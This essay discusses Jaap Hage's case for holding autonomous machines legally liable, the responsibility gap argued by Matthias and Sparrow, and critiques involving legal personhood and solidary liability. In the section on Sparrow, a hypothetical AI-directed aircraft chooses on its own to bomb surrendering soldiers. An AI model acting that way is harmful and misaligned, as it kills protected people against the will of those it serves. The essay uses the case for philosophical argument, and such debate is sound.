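# Jaap Hage's view of machine liability, the responsibility gap and his critics

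## The responsibility gap described by Matthias and Sparrow

Jaap Hage, a Dutch legal theorist, argued in 2017 that nothing in principle stops the law from holding autonomous machines themselves liable for what they do. In his view, whether lawmakers should do so depends only on the consequences, and he left open whether it would be desirable at present.

Hage's argument has its background in what philosophers call the responsibility gap, which arises when a machine causes harm and no one can properly bear responsibility for it. Andreas Matthias, then at the computing centre of the University of Kassel, introduced the term in 2004 in discussing learning machines. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons. Much of the later debate goes back to these two papers.

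### How makers and users lose control

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the idea that responsibility requires control. On this account, a person has control if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action, can decide freely, and can choose among suitable alternatives.

For ordinary machines, this divides responsibility fairly clearly between operator and manufacturer. The operator is responsible as long as the machine works as specified, because the manufacturer passed control to her by explaining in the operating manual what to expect. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible. The same applies to a candle, though its manual is implicit. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. A few accidents fall under neither rule. For example,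 if a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is at fault and society bears the loss.

Matthias worries that learning machines will make such cases common. His example is an elevator that adjusts its own program to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the program will settle on short waiting times in the long run, but she could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait, because the elevator had changed its settings since it left the factory. In Matthias's view, her critics cannot rely on statistics either, because nobody can predict what a given elevator will do from knowing that 97% of elevators run close to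 their best performance.

Matthias traces the loss of control through the history of programming. Someone who writes a conventional program line by line can inspect every instruction, so she is responsible for every error. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read directly, and its makers have to infer its behaviour from tests. A reinforcement learning system may go on learning after it has entered service, and its makers have to permit errors because it learns by trial and error. In genetic programming, a simulated evolution produces the software, which puts another layer of machine-written code between the programmer and her product. Finally, a program or robot that operates far from its maker may do damage long before she hears of it.

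Human supervision would restore control, but Matthias thinks it is often impossible. Some machines have information that their operators lack, and others work too fast for people to monitor. A system that diagnoses lung cancer in a remote area is used because no pathologist is available. Society must therefore either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept harms for which no one is responsible.

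Matthias attributes the faulty behaviour to the machine, not to its designer or operator. He never asks whether the machine could be held responsible for it, because the gap he describes concerns only human responsibility.

### A weapon that commits a war crime

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) also considers whether the machine itself could be responsible. He writes about war, where he thinks the lack of a responsible party is especially serious. In his view, fighting justly requires that someone can answer for each death. He argues that killing people without meeting this condition treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

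Sparrow then imagines an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow rules out a targeting error or a confused order. The aircraft knew the full situation and acted for its own reasons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would have been too burdensome or because the bombing would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime.

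Sparrow would blame the programmers of an autonomous weapon if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle takes on the risk. More importantly, an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

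Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. This fits how people treat artillery, where an officer who orders fire accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow grants that the comparison may work for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. He argues that it fails once the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does without determining it. In his view, punishing the officer becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous.

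The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. For Sparrow, holding someone morally responsible means treating them as a proper target of blame or praise, and so of punishment or reward. If nobody can conceive of punishing a machine, it makes no sense to call it responsible. A state could, he suggests, dock the machine's wages if it earned any, restrain it, damage it, or destroy it as a form of capital punishment. These measures might satisfy a desire for revenge, but he denies that they would be punishment unless the machine suffered and its suffering mattered to people in the way human suffering does. A grieving relative, for example, would not be satisfied to hear that the machine's gears were short of oil. People would also have to feel that they had done the machine a serious wrong if it later turned out to be innocent.

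Sparrow defends this step briefly, though much rests on it. He assumes that the most plausible theories of punishment require suffering. In a note he finds this requirement in retributive theories, which justify punishment by what offenders deserve, and suggests that deterrence requires suffering too. But he allows that punishment meant to reform the offender might not. Anyone who cares mainly about future behaviour therefore has some room to disagree with him, and this is roughly Hage's position.

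Sparrow believes that a future machine could not suffer in the required way, though he does not try to settle the question. If one could, he adds, it would be a moral person, and its destruction in battle would be as bad as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to fight. For the foreseeable future, he expects autonomous weapons to resemble child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but are not moral agents who can answer for themselves. He concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical. His conclusion applies to weapons with much more autonomy than those of 2007. He compares the 2007 weapons to other long-range weapons that sometimes go astray.

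### The argument in two premises

Put together, the two papers give a short argument:

1. No human had the control over the machine's act that responsibility requires.
2. The machine itself cannot be responsible.

If both premises are true, nobody is responsible. Matthias argues only for premise 1, while Sparrow argues for both.

They also support premise 1 differently. Matthias thinks it is enough that people cannot foresee or correct what the machine does. Sparrow requires more than unpredictability, as his remarks on artillery show. By his standard, the owner who installs the learning elevator looks a lot like the officer who orders artillery fire, and may well be responsible for the missed meeting. A critic who answers one version of premise 1 may therefore not have answered the other.

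In an early reply, *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens give up the link between responsibility and control. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a military conflict, and propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for what the robots do. Someone would then answer for the deaths. But Sparrow objected that punishing an officer for acts outside his control is unfair, and it is not obvious that volunteering makes it fair.

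### Moral responsibility and legal liability

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and Sparrow also has both in mind, but a person can bear one without the other. Someone is morally responsible if they are a fitting target of blame or praise, and legally liable if they must bear legal consequences, such as damages or punishment, which a legislature can attach by rule. Under strict liability, for example, a court can order a person to pay regardless of what she intended or how careful she was. Such a rule could make the elevator's owner compensate the executive even though the owner did nothing wrong.

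Lawmakers can close a gap in compensation by deciding who pays. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, objects that such solutions often rest on a conventional agreement and avoid the central issue. This objection seems right about blame, but it is weaker if the aim is to compensate a victim.

Criminal law is harder to extend to robots. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, reviews doctrines that the legal scholar Neha Jain had applied to autonomous weapons. Under one of them, innocent agency, a woman who asks her ten-year-old son to put sugar she has poisoned in his father's tea commits the crime through the child. A commander could likewise commit a crime through a robot if he intended or knew what it would do. Another doctrine, command responsibility, covers superiors who had effective control over their subordinates, knew or should have known of their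 crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. With an unpredictable robot, prosecutors would probably have to show recklessness or negligence. It is unclear what a reasonable commander should have foreseen if no robot had done such a thing before, and Danaher notes that a very low bar for guilt could discourage the development of useful machines. Premise 1 therefore still has some force in criminal law.

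In a later work, *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) repeats that humans cannot justly be held responsible for certain learning machines, and proposes five criteria for the purely legal responsibility of machines. He wants the criteria to fit both analytic philosophy and legal practice while avoiding the mind-body problem, which is how mental states relate to physical ones. He also suggests that Stahl's concept of "quasi-responsibility" might help with the gap. This brings him closer to Hage, since a machine could then be legally responsible without proof that it has a mind. Premise 2 might then be false of legal responsibility, though it would remain true of moral responsibility.

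The word "responsibility" has further meanings, and the usual guide to them is the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. He distinguished four senses with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer analyses in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*:

- **Role-responsibility** is a matter of the duties that come with a position. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew.
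- **Causal responsibility** means having brought something about. The captain maintained that exceptional winter storms were responsible for the loss of the ship.
- **Liability-responsibility** means having to face legal or moral consequences. A court found the captain criminally responsible for his negligent conduct.
- **Capacity-responsibility** is the ability to understand what is required and to act accordingly. Despite rumours that the captain was insane, his doctors considered him responsible for his actions.

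A machine can be responsible in the causal sense, just as a storm can, and its designers keep their role-responsibility, such as a duty to test it properly. The gap argument is about liability-responsibility, and Sparrow mainly has punishment in mind. The argument against holding the machine liable is that it lacks the capacities that liability presupposes. Hage uses only two of these notions. He calls an agent "responsible" when an act is ascribed to it as its cause, and "liable" when it has to bear the consequences.

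### Whether philosophers still believe in the gap

Calderonio divides writers on the subject into those who accept the gap, those who accept it but think it solvable, and those who reject it, and finds no consensus on any solution to the moral problem. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a gap. The overview article *Responsibility Gaps* defines one as a case where leading theories of moral responsibility assign people less responsibility than strong intuitions demand. On that definition, whether a gap exists depends on which theory of responsibility is correct and how far one trusts the intuition that someone must be responsible.

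Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, deny that a gap has to arise. They say that on the classical account, a person is responsible if she helped cause the outcome, could weigh her options and decide, and had the relevant knowledge. Matthias and Sparrow add that she must have control over events once they are under way. Lauwaert and Oimann counter with the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She had no control during the seizure, but they consider her responsible because she knew the risk and chose to drive. They reach the same conclusion about a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the user of a self-driving car, because both know, or should know, that civilians or cyclists may be hit, even if they can't predict the particular accident.

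The example seriously weakens premise 1, at least where the risk is well known. Matthias has a partial answer, though. The driver could have stayed at home, but Matthias claims that society cannot do without many learning machines and that simpler, safer ones could not do the work. If using the machine was reasonable, blaming the user looks harsher than blaming the driver. Lauwaert and Oimann also concede that there may be a gap when the consequences are unforeseeable. A lot therefore depends on whether it is enough to know that a weapon might kill civilians, or whether the commander must have been able to foresee something closer to what actually happened.

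They side with Sparrow on premise 2 for now. They write that it would be absurd to hold present machines responsible, because blame and punishment cannot affect such machines. They do not rule out that later machines might feel pain, but pain alone would not be enough to make them responsible, since dogs feel pain and people do not hold dogs morally responsible.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), goes further and finds an "abundance" of responsible people. Kiener proposes that a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if she was not at fault. For example, a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck owes the parents an account of what happened, and it would be callous of him to dismiss it as nothing to do with him. When an autonomous vehicle kills someone, many people contributed, from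 software engineers and testers to the user, and Kiener sees the practical difficulty in dealing with so many answerable people at once. Answerability is weaker than strict liability, because someone who took due care can still escape blame and legal penalties. For the same reason, Kiener's view does not quite refute Sparrow. The relatives of the bombed soldiers would get explanations, perhaps from many people, but there might still be nobody to punish.

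Lauwaert and Oimann doubt that a responsibility gap would be so bad, though they don't claim it would never be a problem. One purpose of holding people responsible is to prevent a repetition, and a programmer may be able to do that by repairing the system. Another is to affirm the victim's dignity, which a funeral can also do. The point about prevention is persuasive as long as someone can find and fix the fault. The funeral is less convincing as a substitute for blame. They say punishment is meant to mark the death as a wrong, and a funeral honours the dead person without doing that.

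Among lawyers, Gervais and Nay (2026) approach the problem through intent in *The Phantom Agent*. AI systems now negotiate, give advice and adapt to obstacles in ways that look intentional, yet they are not legal persons and have no minds in the conventional sense. Gervais and Nay argue that this apparent impasse is resolved once intent is understood by its function in law. They say courts routinely infer or impute intent, and sometimes treat it as a fiction, to allocate blame and manage risk, and have never simply reported on inner mental states. If they are right, the absence of a mind does not by itself settle how the law should treat a machine's conduct, but their argument does not address Sparrow's point about suffering.

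## Hage's argument that machines can be held liable

Hage published his argument in 2017 in a special issue of *Artificial Intelligence and Law* that he edited with Bartosz Brożek and Bipin Indurkhya. In two other papers in the issue, Bryson, Diamantis and Grant opposed holding machines liable because they thought the disadvantages would probably outweigh the benefits, and Brożek and Jakubiec opposed it because they thought it would not work. Both groups agreed with Hage that a legal system could be set up to hold machines liable.

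Hage had already circulated a version of the article as a working paper, *Should Autonomous Agents Be Liable for What They Do?* (2016). There he gave a "guardedly affirmative" answer to whether machine liability is desirable, saying that it sometimes is, depending on the circumstances. The journal article is more reserved. This may not reflect a change of mind, because Hage published the working paper as a book chapter in December 2017 with the same title and abstract.

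In the working paper Hage also explains which way his comparison runs. He does not claim that machines are like people. He claims that people are like machines, and that whatever justifies holding people liable may therefore apply to machines too. The argument in the journal article has four steps:

1. Intention and free will, as mental phenomena, make no difference to what physically happens.
2. Agency, causation and responsibility are things that people attribute, and they can attribute them to machines.
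3. Nobody deserves to be liable, because nobody has the kind of capacity that desert requires.
4. Only good consequences can justify liability, for humans and machines alike.

### Do intentions make a difference?

People act intentionally and, it seems, of their own free will. Hage grants for the sake of argument that machines have neither intentions nor a will. But the actions of machines, like those of people, are part of a chain of physical events. Scientists assume that laws connect physical events only to other physical events, and Hage thinks this assumption has worked well. He sees no evidence that a mental event "as such" ever influences a physical one. If intentions don't affect what happens, they seem a doubtful reason for holding only humans responsible.

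The words "as such" matter because Hage thinks it quite likely that intentions have counterparts in the brain, and that these brain states cause people's movements. He denies only that the mental side adds anything. In *The compatibilist fallacy*, another article from 2017, he describes two ways to understand this. One is epiphenomenalism, the view that mental states are side effects of brain states. An intention is then like the colour of an object, which depends on the light the object reflects but does not influence that light. The other is the identity theory, the view that an intention is a brain state under another description.

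The identity theory is a problem for Hage's first step. If a driver's intention to brake is a brain state, and that brain state moves her foot, then her intention moves her foot. Hage could reply that he means only the conscious experience of intending. But it is unclear whether this experience matters much in law. A court in a murder trial must decide whether the defendant planned the killing, and the plan affected what happened regardless of how having it felt.

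Hage could give a better reply. If an intention is just a state that guides behaviour towards a goal, some machines may have intentions too, and the difference he started from disappears. His conclusion would still hold for those machines, but it would be harder to defend for a simple thermostat.

### What people attribute

Hage's view of agency is attributivism, according to which people ascribe agency, intention and responsibility to one another within a social practice. They know what it is like to act on purpose and project this experience onto others. He contrasts this with what he calls the realist view, that people perceive intentions much as they perceive a house, which exists whether or not anyone looks at it. He is not sure that anyone explicitly holds the realist view.

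He extends this account to acts and causes. A father who deliberately fails to feed his baby has acted, even if he did not move. Lawyers who look for the cause of some damage have to decide what to count as the cause. Responsibility is similar, in Hage's view. People can discover facts that are grounds for attributing responsibility, but they cannot discover responsibility itself the way they would discover a pond in a forest.

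Since attribution depends on human minds, people could in theory attribute agency to anything. A tribe may blame a drought on the anger of the gods, and legal systems hold organisations liable for their acts. Nothing prevents lawmakers from treating machines the same way.

That machines can be held liable does not by itself show much. In *The compatibilist fallacy*, Hage points out that a society could hold all dog breeders collectively responsible for what any dog in the country did. Hardly anyone would want that, so he still has to explain when attributing responsibility is a good idea.

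Part of Hage's answer comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed attributing beliefs and desires to a system when this is the best way to explain or predict its behaviour. This approach works for students who come to a lecture because they want to know what will be in the exam, and also for a chess program or a cruise missile that changes course to avoid defences. Hage concludes that it is desirable to attribute agency and responsibility to some machines. He uses "responsible" here in his narrow causal sense, so whether the machine should also be liable is a separate question.

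### The driver with quarrelling children

A common reason for making someone liable is that she deserves it. In tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongful harm, a judge can justify holding a defendant liable by showing that the defendant meets the law's conditions. Hage objects that this does not justify having tort law in the first place.

He illustrates the point in *The compatibilist fallacy* with a community that predicts whether marriages will be happy by having the groom draw up to five playing cards. Three red cards mean a happy marriage, and so does the ace of spades if it comes first. One groom draws the ace of hearts and then the ace of spades. The members could argue at length about what their rules imply for him, but an outsider would say the practice makes no sense. Hage thinks the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin reasons like the members when he looks for the best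 interpretation of the practice of holding people responsible in order to defend it.

Hage thinks that justifying desert from outside the practice would require showing that people can avoid wrongdoing because they recognise that it is wrong. This means asking what people can do even when they don't do it. He borrows the idea of possible worlds, complete ways that things might have been. An agent can do something, relative to a set of constraints, if she does it in some possible world that satisfies those constraints. The constraints may include particular facts as well as laws. For example, John could have red hair if the only constraints are the laws of physics, but not if they also include the fact that he has just dyed it brown.

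Some personal facts have to count, or everyone would have the same capacities. If Jane can't drive, she may have been unable to visit her mother. Deciding which facts to include is difficult.

Hage's main example is a driver called Claude, who causes an accident because his children distract him by quarrelling in the back seat. The question is whether he could have avoided the accident.

Suppose the constraints include every fact about Claude, including the quarrel and the exact state of his brain, and all the laws of nature. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature allow only one outcome, the accident. If determinism is false, he might have braked in time. But the constraints already include everything about him, so nothing about him is left to settle whether he brakes, and it is a matter of chance. Hage argues that in both cases the outcome did not depend on Claude in a way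 that would make him deserve liability.

Now suppose that a court considers Claude's general ability to drive but ignores the quarrel. Then there is a possible world in which he watches the road, so he could have avoided the accident. According to Hage, lawyers actually reason this way. But the court had to choose to ignore the quarrel, and it would probably not ignore a sudden stroke. Hage regards this choice as normative and as part of the same judgment as holding Claude responsible. The court therefore cannot use Claude's capacity as an independent reason for holding him liable.

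If Hage is right, Claude does not deserve liability, and a self-driving car that caused the same accident would not deserve it either.

### Replies from compatibilists

Compatibilists believe that people can be free or responsible even if determinism is true. The legal scholar Stephen Morse, a compatibilist whom Hage quotes at length in *The compatibilist fallacy*, thinks that a general capacity for rationality is enough for responsibility, even if a person fails to use it on a particular occasion. Claude, for example, understands that drivers must watch the road, and he can normally do so. Small children and people with severe dementia lack this capacity, which is why the law excuses them.

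The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) describes several attempts to make this idea precise. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask whether the process that actually led to an act would have responded to other reasons. The new dispositionalists keep fixed whatever underlies an ability and vary the circumstances. If Claude would watch the road in a suitable range of other situations, he was able to do so this time too, even if determinism is true.

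This reply has some force, because people always leave out some facts when they talk about abilities. A car in a locked garage can do 150 kilometres an hour, and saying so is not a moral judgment. Someone has to select the facts, but Hage seems to conclude too quickly that the selection is therefore normative.

Hage could answer that the selection of situations matters little for the car. With Claude, someone has to decide how closely the other situations must resemble the real one. He may fail in most of them if they all include quarrelling children, but will usually succeed if they do not. Only a view about what drivers ought to cope with seems able to settle this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open a related question, whether the new dispositionalists are entitled to consider only situations in which nothing interferes with the ability.

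List (2023), in *Mechanical Choices*, offers a way to select the facts without relying on a norm. To explain why a man votes for a populist party, a social scientist has to assume that he had options and chose one of them. She describes him in terms of his beliefs and desires, which many different brain states can underlie. A man in a given psychological state could therefore do different things, depending on the details of his brain, so several futures are psychologically open to him even if only one is physically possible. List regards this openness as real because the best explanations of human behaviour depend on it. On his account, the details of the brain can be left out because they are not part of the explanation, and nobody has to decide first whether the man is to blame.

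It is less clear that this helps with Claude. His distraction is a psychological fact, so List would presumably have to count it. If Claude could either notice the danger or miss it while his psychology stayed the same, then which one happened looks like luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection to List, and it closely resembles Hage's claim that an undetermined act is arbitrary. List also rejects retributive punishment for independent reasons, so he would not restore everything Hage attacks.

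Other compatibilists deny that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. In an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones shoots Smith for his own reasons, unaware that a man named Black would have made him shoot if he had wavered. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, but he still seems responsible. If so, the fact that Claude could not have avoided the accident does not show that he is blameless.

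Hage would probably answer that this reaction to Jones comes from the very practice that needs justifying. The philosopher P. F. Strawson would not have been persuaded, because he thought that resentment and indignation are so much a part of human life that people can hardly imagine giving them up. He may be right, but that would not provide the justification for these attitudes that Hage is asking for.

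*Responsibility, liability and retribution* (2021), a later chapter in a volume that Hage co-edited, puts the burden of proof on compatibilists, who would have to show that the scientific view of people and the view from experience are about the same thing, and that keeping both is desirable.

The dispute has limited bearing on machine liability. If a general ability to respond to reasons is enough for desert, a machine with that ability might deserve liability too. Since courts already impose strict liability without asking what anyone deserves, lawmakers could make a machine liable whoever is right about Claude. If the compatibilists are right, Hage mainly has to give up the claim that people are no more deserving than simple machines.

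### Three purposes of liability

If desert cannot justify liability, Hage thinks that only its effects can. He considers three purposes:

- influencing the future behaviour of the agent who is held liable
- influencing the future behaviour of other agents
- satisfying people who believe that agents should bear the consequences of what they did

Hage postulates these purposes without arguing that they are good, though he adds in a note that he is a kind of utilitarian and thinks they contribute to happiness. A defender of desert might say that she could postulate desert just as easily. Hage could answer that desert, unlike his three purposes, depends on the agent having been able to act differently in the past.

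Hage expects liability to serve all three for humans, though he admits he is speculating and that only empirical research could settle the matter. He also thinks that the satisfaction people get from seeing offenders held liable rests on the false belief that the offenders deserve it.

Hage has doubts about each purpose in the case of machines. Whether liability changes a machine's own behaviour depends on the machine. A simple program takes no account of liability, so there is little point in imposing it. A programmer who knows that her program will be held liable may make it extra careful not to harm anyone, but then the programmer has responded to the liability, not the program. The closest parallel to a human would be a program that takes its possible liability into account when deciding what to do. Such a program could not be confined to a single task like online trading, but would need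 a wider aim, such as making a profit or contributing to society. In 2017 Hage knew of no working system of this kind, but he thought it quite likely that people could already build one. A self-driving car has different equipment for input and output from a trading program, but he did not think that having a body made a fundamental difference.

Holding a machine liable affects other agents less than holding a human liable does, because people do not identify with machines, but Hage thinks some effect remains. People might reason that if even machines are held liable, they themselves certainly will be. Sophisticated machines might also learn from what happens to other machines, if liability can influence them at all.

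He is most doubtful about popular satisfaction. Most people do not believe that machines deserve to be liable, so they would gain little from seeing machines held liable. In a note he mentions an exception suggested by Joanna Bryson, one of his opponents in the special issue. Some people think a machine that earns money, for instance by trading shares, deserves to be taxed.

Hage therefore does not conclude that machine liability is desirable now, since making programmers or users liable may work better. He regards this as an empirical question whose answer may differ between systems and change over time.

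Hage's approach has critics even when it is applied to humans. *Responsibility and Mental Capacity*, a chapter on criminal law, argues that compatibilism is the only secure basis for criminal responsibility if determinism is true, and that it respects people as moral agents. A common objection to a purely forward-looking system is that it might punish an innocent person if doing so did enough good. This is a weak objection to fining a trading program but a serious one to replacing desert throughout the law.

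### Where Hage stands on the responsibility gap

Hage does not discuss the responsibility gap, and his reference list includes neither Matthias nor Sparrow. Readers have to infer from his text what he would say about it.

The gap argument depends on the machine itself not being responsible, and Hage's conclusion contradicts this for legal liability. Sparrow held that a machine cannot be punished unless it can suffer, but none of Hage's three purposes requires the machine to suffer. If a legal measure made Sparrow's aircraft less likely to bomb surrendering soldiers again, it would serve Hage's first purpose. Sparrow did not think that penalties for a machine would satisfy the soldiers' relatives, and Hage similarly doubts that most people would gain much satisfaction from machine liability.

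If Hage's dilemma is sound, the human pilot in Sparrow's comparison deserves punishment no more than the aircraft does. A gap in deserved blame then arises whenever anyone does harm, so learning machines did not create it. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, draws on philosophers who are sceptical about desert to reach a similar conclusion. Gogoshin accepts that AI systems cannot deserve blame and that gaps arise, but denies that the gaps are unique to AI.

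The other premise of the gap argument is that no human had the control that responsibility requires. If liability does not depend on desert, a lack of control need not rule it out. Hage writes in *The compatibilist fallacy* that a society can logically hold people responsible for acts they cannot influence at all. Lawmakers could therefore make the manufacturer of Matthias's elevator liable for the executive's missed meeting if this had good effects, such as more careful design. The manufacturer would still have had no control over that particular wait, so Hage's view weakens the premise only by making control less important.

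Under Hage's three purposes, Sparrow's complaint about fairness to the officer counts for little, except that people might be dissatisfied to see him punished. Giving fairness so little weight may be acceptable when the law is only deciding who pays for a missed meeting, but it is much harder to accept when an officer could go to prison.

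## Whether machine liability would let people escape accountability

In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on robotics that asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots in the long run. The most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The AI researcher Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against this proposal in the same special issue as Hage's article. They feared that people would use such robots to escape the consequences of their own conduct.

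### Personhood as a useful fiction

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant define a legal person as anything that has rights or duties in a legal system, and they do not say that a robot is the wrong kind of thing to be one. Legislators have given this status to corporations and to the Whanganui River in New Zealand. The three writers call legal personhood a fiction because the law treats the entity as if it were a person, though the effects are real.

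The law can also give a legal person some rights and duties without others. American corporations, for example, can own property and make contracts, but they cannot invoke the right against self-incrimination in a criminal trial. A legislature therefore has to decide which rights and duties, if any, to give a robot. If it granted "personhood" without specifying them, the courts would have to guess.

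Legal rights and duties may have little effect without a procedure for enforcing them. Ecuador's constitution gives nature a right to respect, but nature cannot go to court, so the constitution lets anyone in the country sue on its behalf. In 2011 private citizens used this rule to stop a road expansion that was damaging a watershed. The International Court of Justice advised in the late 1940s that the United Nations could bring claims against states, but it took another half century to establish that the UN could be responsible for its own breaches. In 2017 there was still no reliable way to sue an international organisation.

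Bryson, Diamantis and Grant would create a new legal person only if doing so served the purposes of the legal system, which they take to be advancing the material interests of existing legal persons and enforcing important moral rights. When equally weighty rights conflict, they give humans priority. In 2017 they saw no robot with a convincing claim to moral rights, so the case for electronic persons had to rest on the benefits to people.

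### The Tin Council and the pierced veil

They expected more harm than benefit, mainly because people could use robots as liability shields. If a robot is liable for its actions, a company has a reason to give it the work most likely to lead to a lawsuit.

Their main example is the International Tin Council, which a group of states set up and used to try to corner the world tin market. The Council ran up debts while its prospects looked good, then could not pay them when the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors could not sue it in the English courts, and it had no money to pay them anyway, so they tried to recover their losses from the member states. In 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected their claims. The creditors had made their contracts with the Council, a separate legal person, and the judges found no rule in English or international law that made its members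 liable for its debts.

Courts can sometimes disregard a legal person and hold the people behind it liable, which lawyers call piercing the veil. In 1926 an arbitral tribunal did something similar when it dealt with the individual members of the Cayuga, who had no standing as a tribe under international law. But the treaty governing that case expressly required the arbitrators to apply principles of fairness. Without such a requirement, a court may have no basis for piercing the veil, and even where the law allows it, judges rarely do it.

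A corporation always has people behind it, whereas a robot may have nobody directing it once it is running. A victim would then have to recover damages from the robot itself, which would need money and someone to represent it in court. Lawmakers could make its creator put money into an account, but that money could soon run out. A court can still imprison a human who has no money, or make him apologise, but Bryson, Diamantis and Grant think such measures would be useless or unsatisfying against a robot.

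A liability shield would be even worse for a pedestrian hit by a robot than it was for the Tin Council's creditors, who had chosen to deal with the Council and could have asked its member states for guarantees. But the creditors lost because no rule made the member states liable, and a legislature that creates electronic persons could write such a rule. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant accept that very careful planning might make robots accountable, which is in tension with their conclusion that the law should ensure synthetic entities never become persons.

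### How much they disagree with Hage

Hage and his opponents agree that machine liability is possible and that the decision to adopt it should depend on its results. They disagree mainly about what those results would be. Hage considers whether liability would change anyone's behaviour or satisfy the public, while Bryson, Diamantis and Grant consider how people would exploit it.

These critics write about legal personhood, which could include many rights that Hage never proposes in his account of liability. A machine that had duties but no rights against humans would avoid part of their objection. But by their definition, any legal duty confers some degree of legal personhood, so Hage's machines would still be legal persons to a small extent.

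It may be hard to keep this personhood limited. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, points out that a wrongdoer can pay damages only if it can own property. A machine that owes damages therefore needs at least the right to hold money, and someone has to decide how much it must hold and who may withdraw it. A central fund could pay instead, but Chesterman thinks this would be closer to compulsory insurance and would make the machine's personality a formality. Authorities could also recall a dangerous machine or revoke its licence without giving it assets or legal personality.

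Hage does not settle where a machine would get the money to pay damages, perhaps because compensating the victim is not one of his three purposes. But most victims want compensation from a civil claim, and a judgment against a machine with no money would not provide it.

### Holding the machine and its operator liable together

Waltermann (2021) argues in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents* that others can still be liable when a machine is. This answers the shield objection, which assumes that if the machine is liable, nobody else is. Waltermann thanks Hage for comments on the article and wrote the 2021 chapter on responsibility, liability and retribution with him, so her article is better read as a development of his position than as independent support for it.

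Lawyers already have rules for damage with more than one responsible party. Waltermann cites the Principles of European Tort Law, a set of non-binding guidelines. Article 9:101 provides for solidary liability, under which the victim may claim the full sum from any one of the liable parties but cannot recover more than her loss. It applies in three situations:

- someone knowingly takes part in, instigates or encourages another's wrongdoing
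- one person's independent behaviour causes damage that is also attributable to another person
- someone is responsible for damage caused by an auxiliary, meaning a helper such as an employee, who is also liable

The rule on auxiliaries seems to fit a robot and its operator best. If there is a reasonable basis for dividing the damage, each party owes only its own part, but a party who wants it divided has to show that basis.

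Waltermann claims only that machine liability would not *necessarily* let people escape accountability, not that lawmakers should adopt this arrangement. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant could accept her claim, given what they say about careful planning. Waltermann agrees with them, in a note, that lawmakers must guard against the abuse they describe. The remaining dispute is whether lawmakers would do so.

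### An example with 100,000 euros of damage

Suppose a delivery robot injures a cyclist, causing 100,000 euros in damage. The manufacturer has paid 20,000 euros into a fund that can be used only for the robot's own debts. If the robot alone is liable, the cyclist receives 20,000 euros and bears the other 80,000. The operator, who sent the robot into traffic and profited from it, pays nothing.

Now suppose the robot and the operator are solidarily liable. The cyclist can claim the whole 100,000 from the operator, or take 20,000 from the fund and 80,000 from the operator. The operator can no longer avoid liability by pointing to the robot, but the cyclist still depends on the operator having enough money. The table gives the most she could receive, in euros.

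| Operator's means | Robot alone liable | Operator alone liable | Both solidarily liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full | 20,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Has only 50,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 70,000 |
| Has nothing, or cannot be found | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

The robot's liability helps the cyclist only if the operator is short of money or has disappeared, and then only up to the amount in the fund. Insurance for 100,000 euros would help her more, and lawmakers could require it without making the robot liable. The robot's liability may affect who bears the cost in the end, because an operator who has paid everything might recover 20,000 euros from the fund, at the manufacturer's expense. But lawmakers could divide the cost between the two companies directly.

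A more serious difficulty is that the operator shares liability with the robot only if some rule makes the operator liable. If the law requires fault and the operator was careful, the cyclist again gets only 20,000 euros. Waltermann's reply therefore works best alongside a rule that makes operators liable without fault. But such a rule already makes the operator pay, so a legislature that has adopted it does not need to hold the robot liable to ensure that someone pays.

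The robot's status could still affect whether its operator is liable. Employers often have to pay for harm an employee causes only if the employee acted wrongly, and in law a mere tool cannot act wrongly. If courts could ascribe a wrongful act to the robot, they could hold its operator liable much as they do an employer. This would require only what Hage calls responsibility, and the robot itself would not have to pay.

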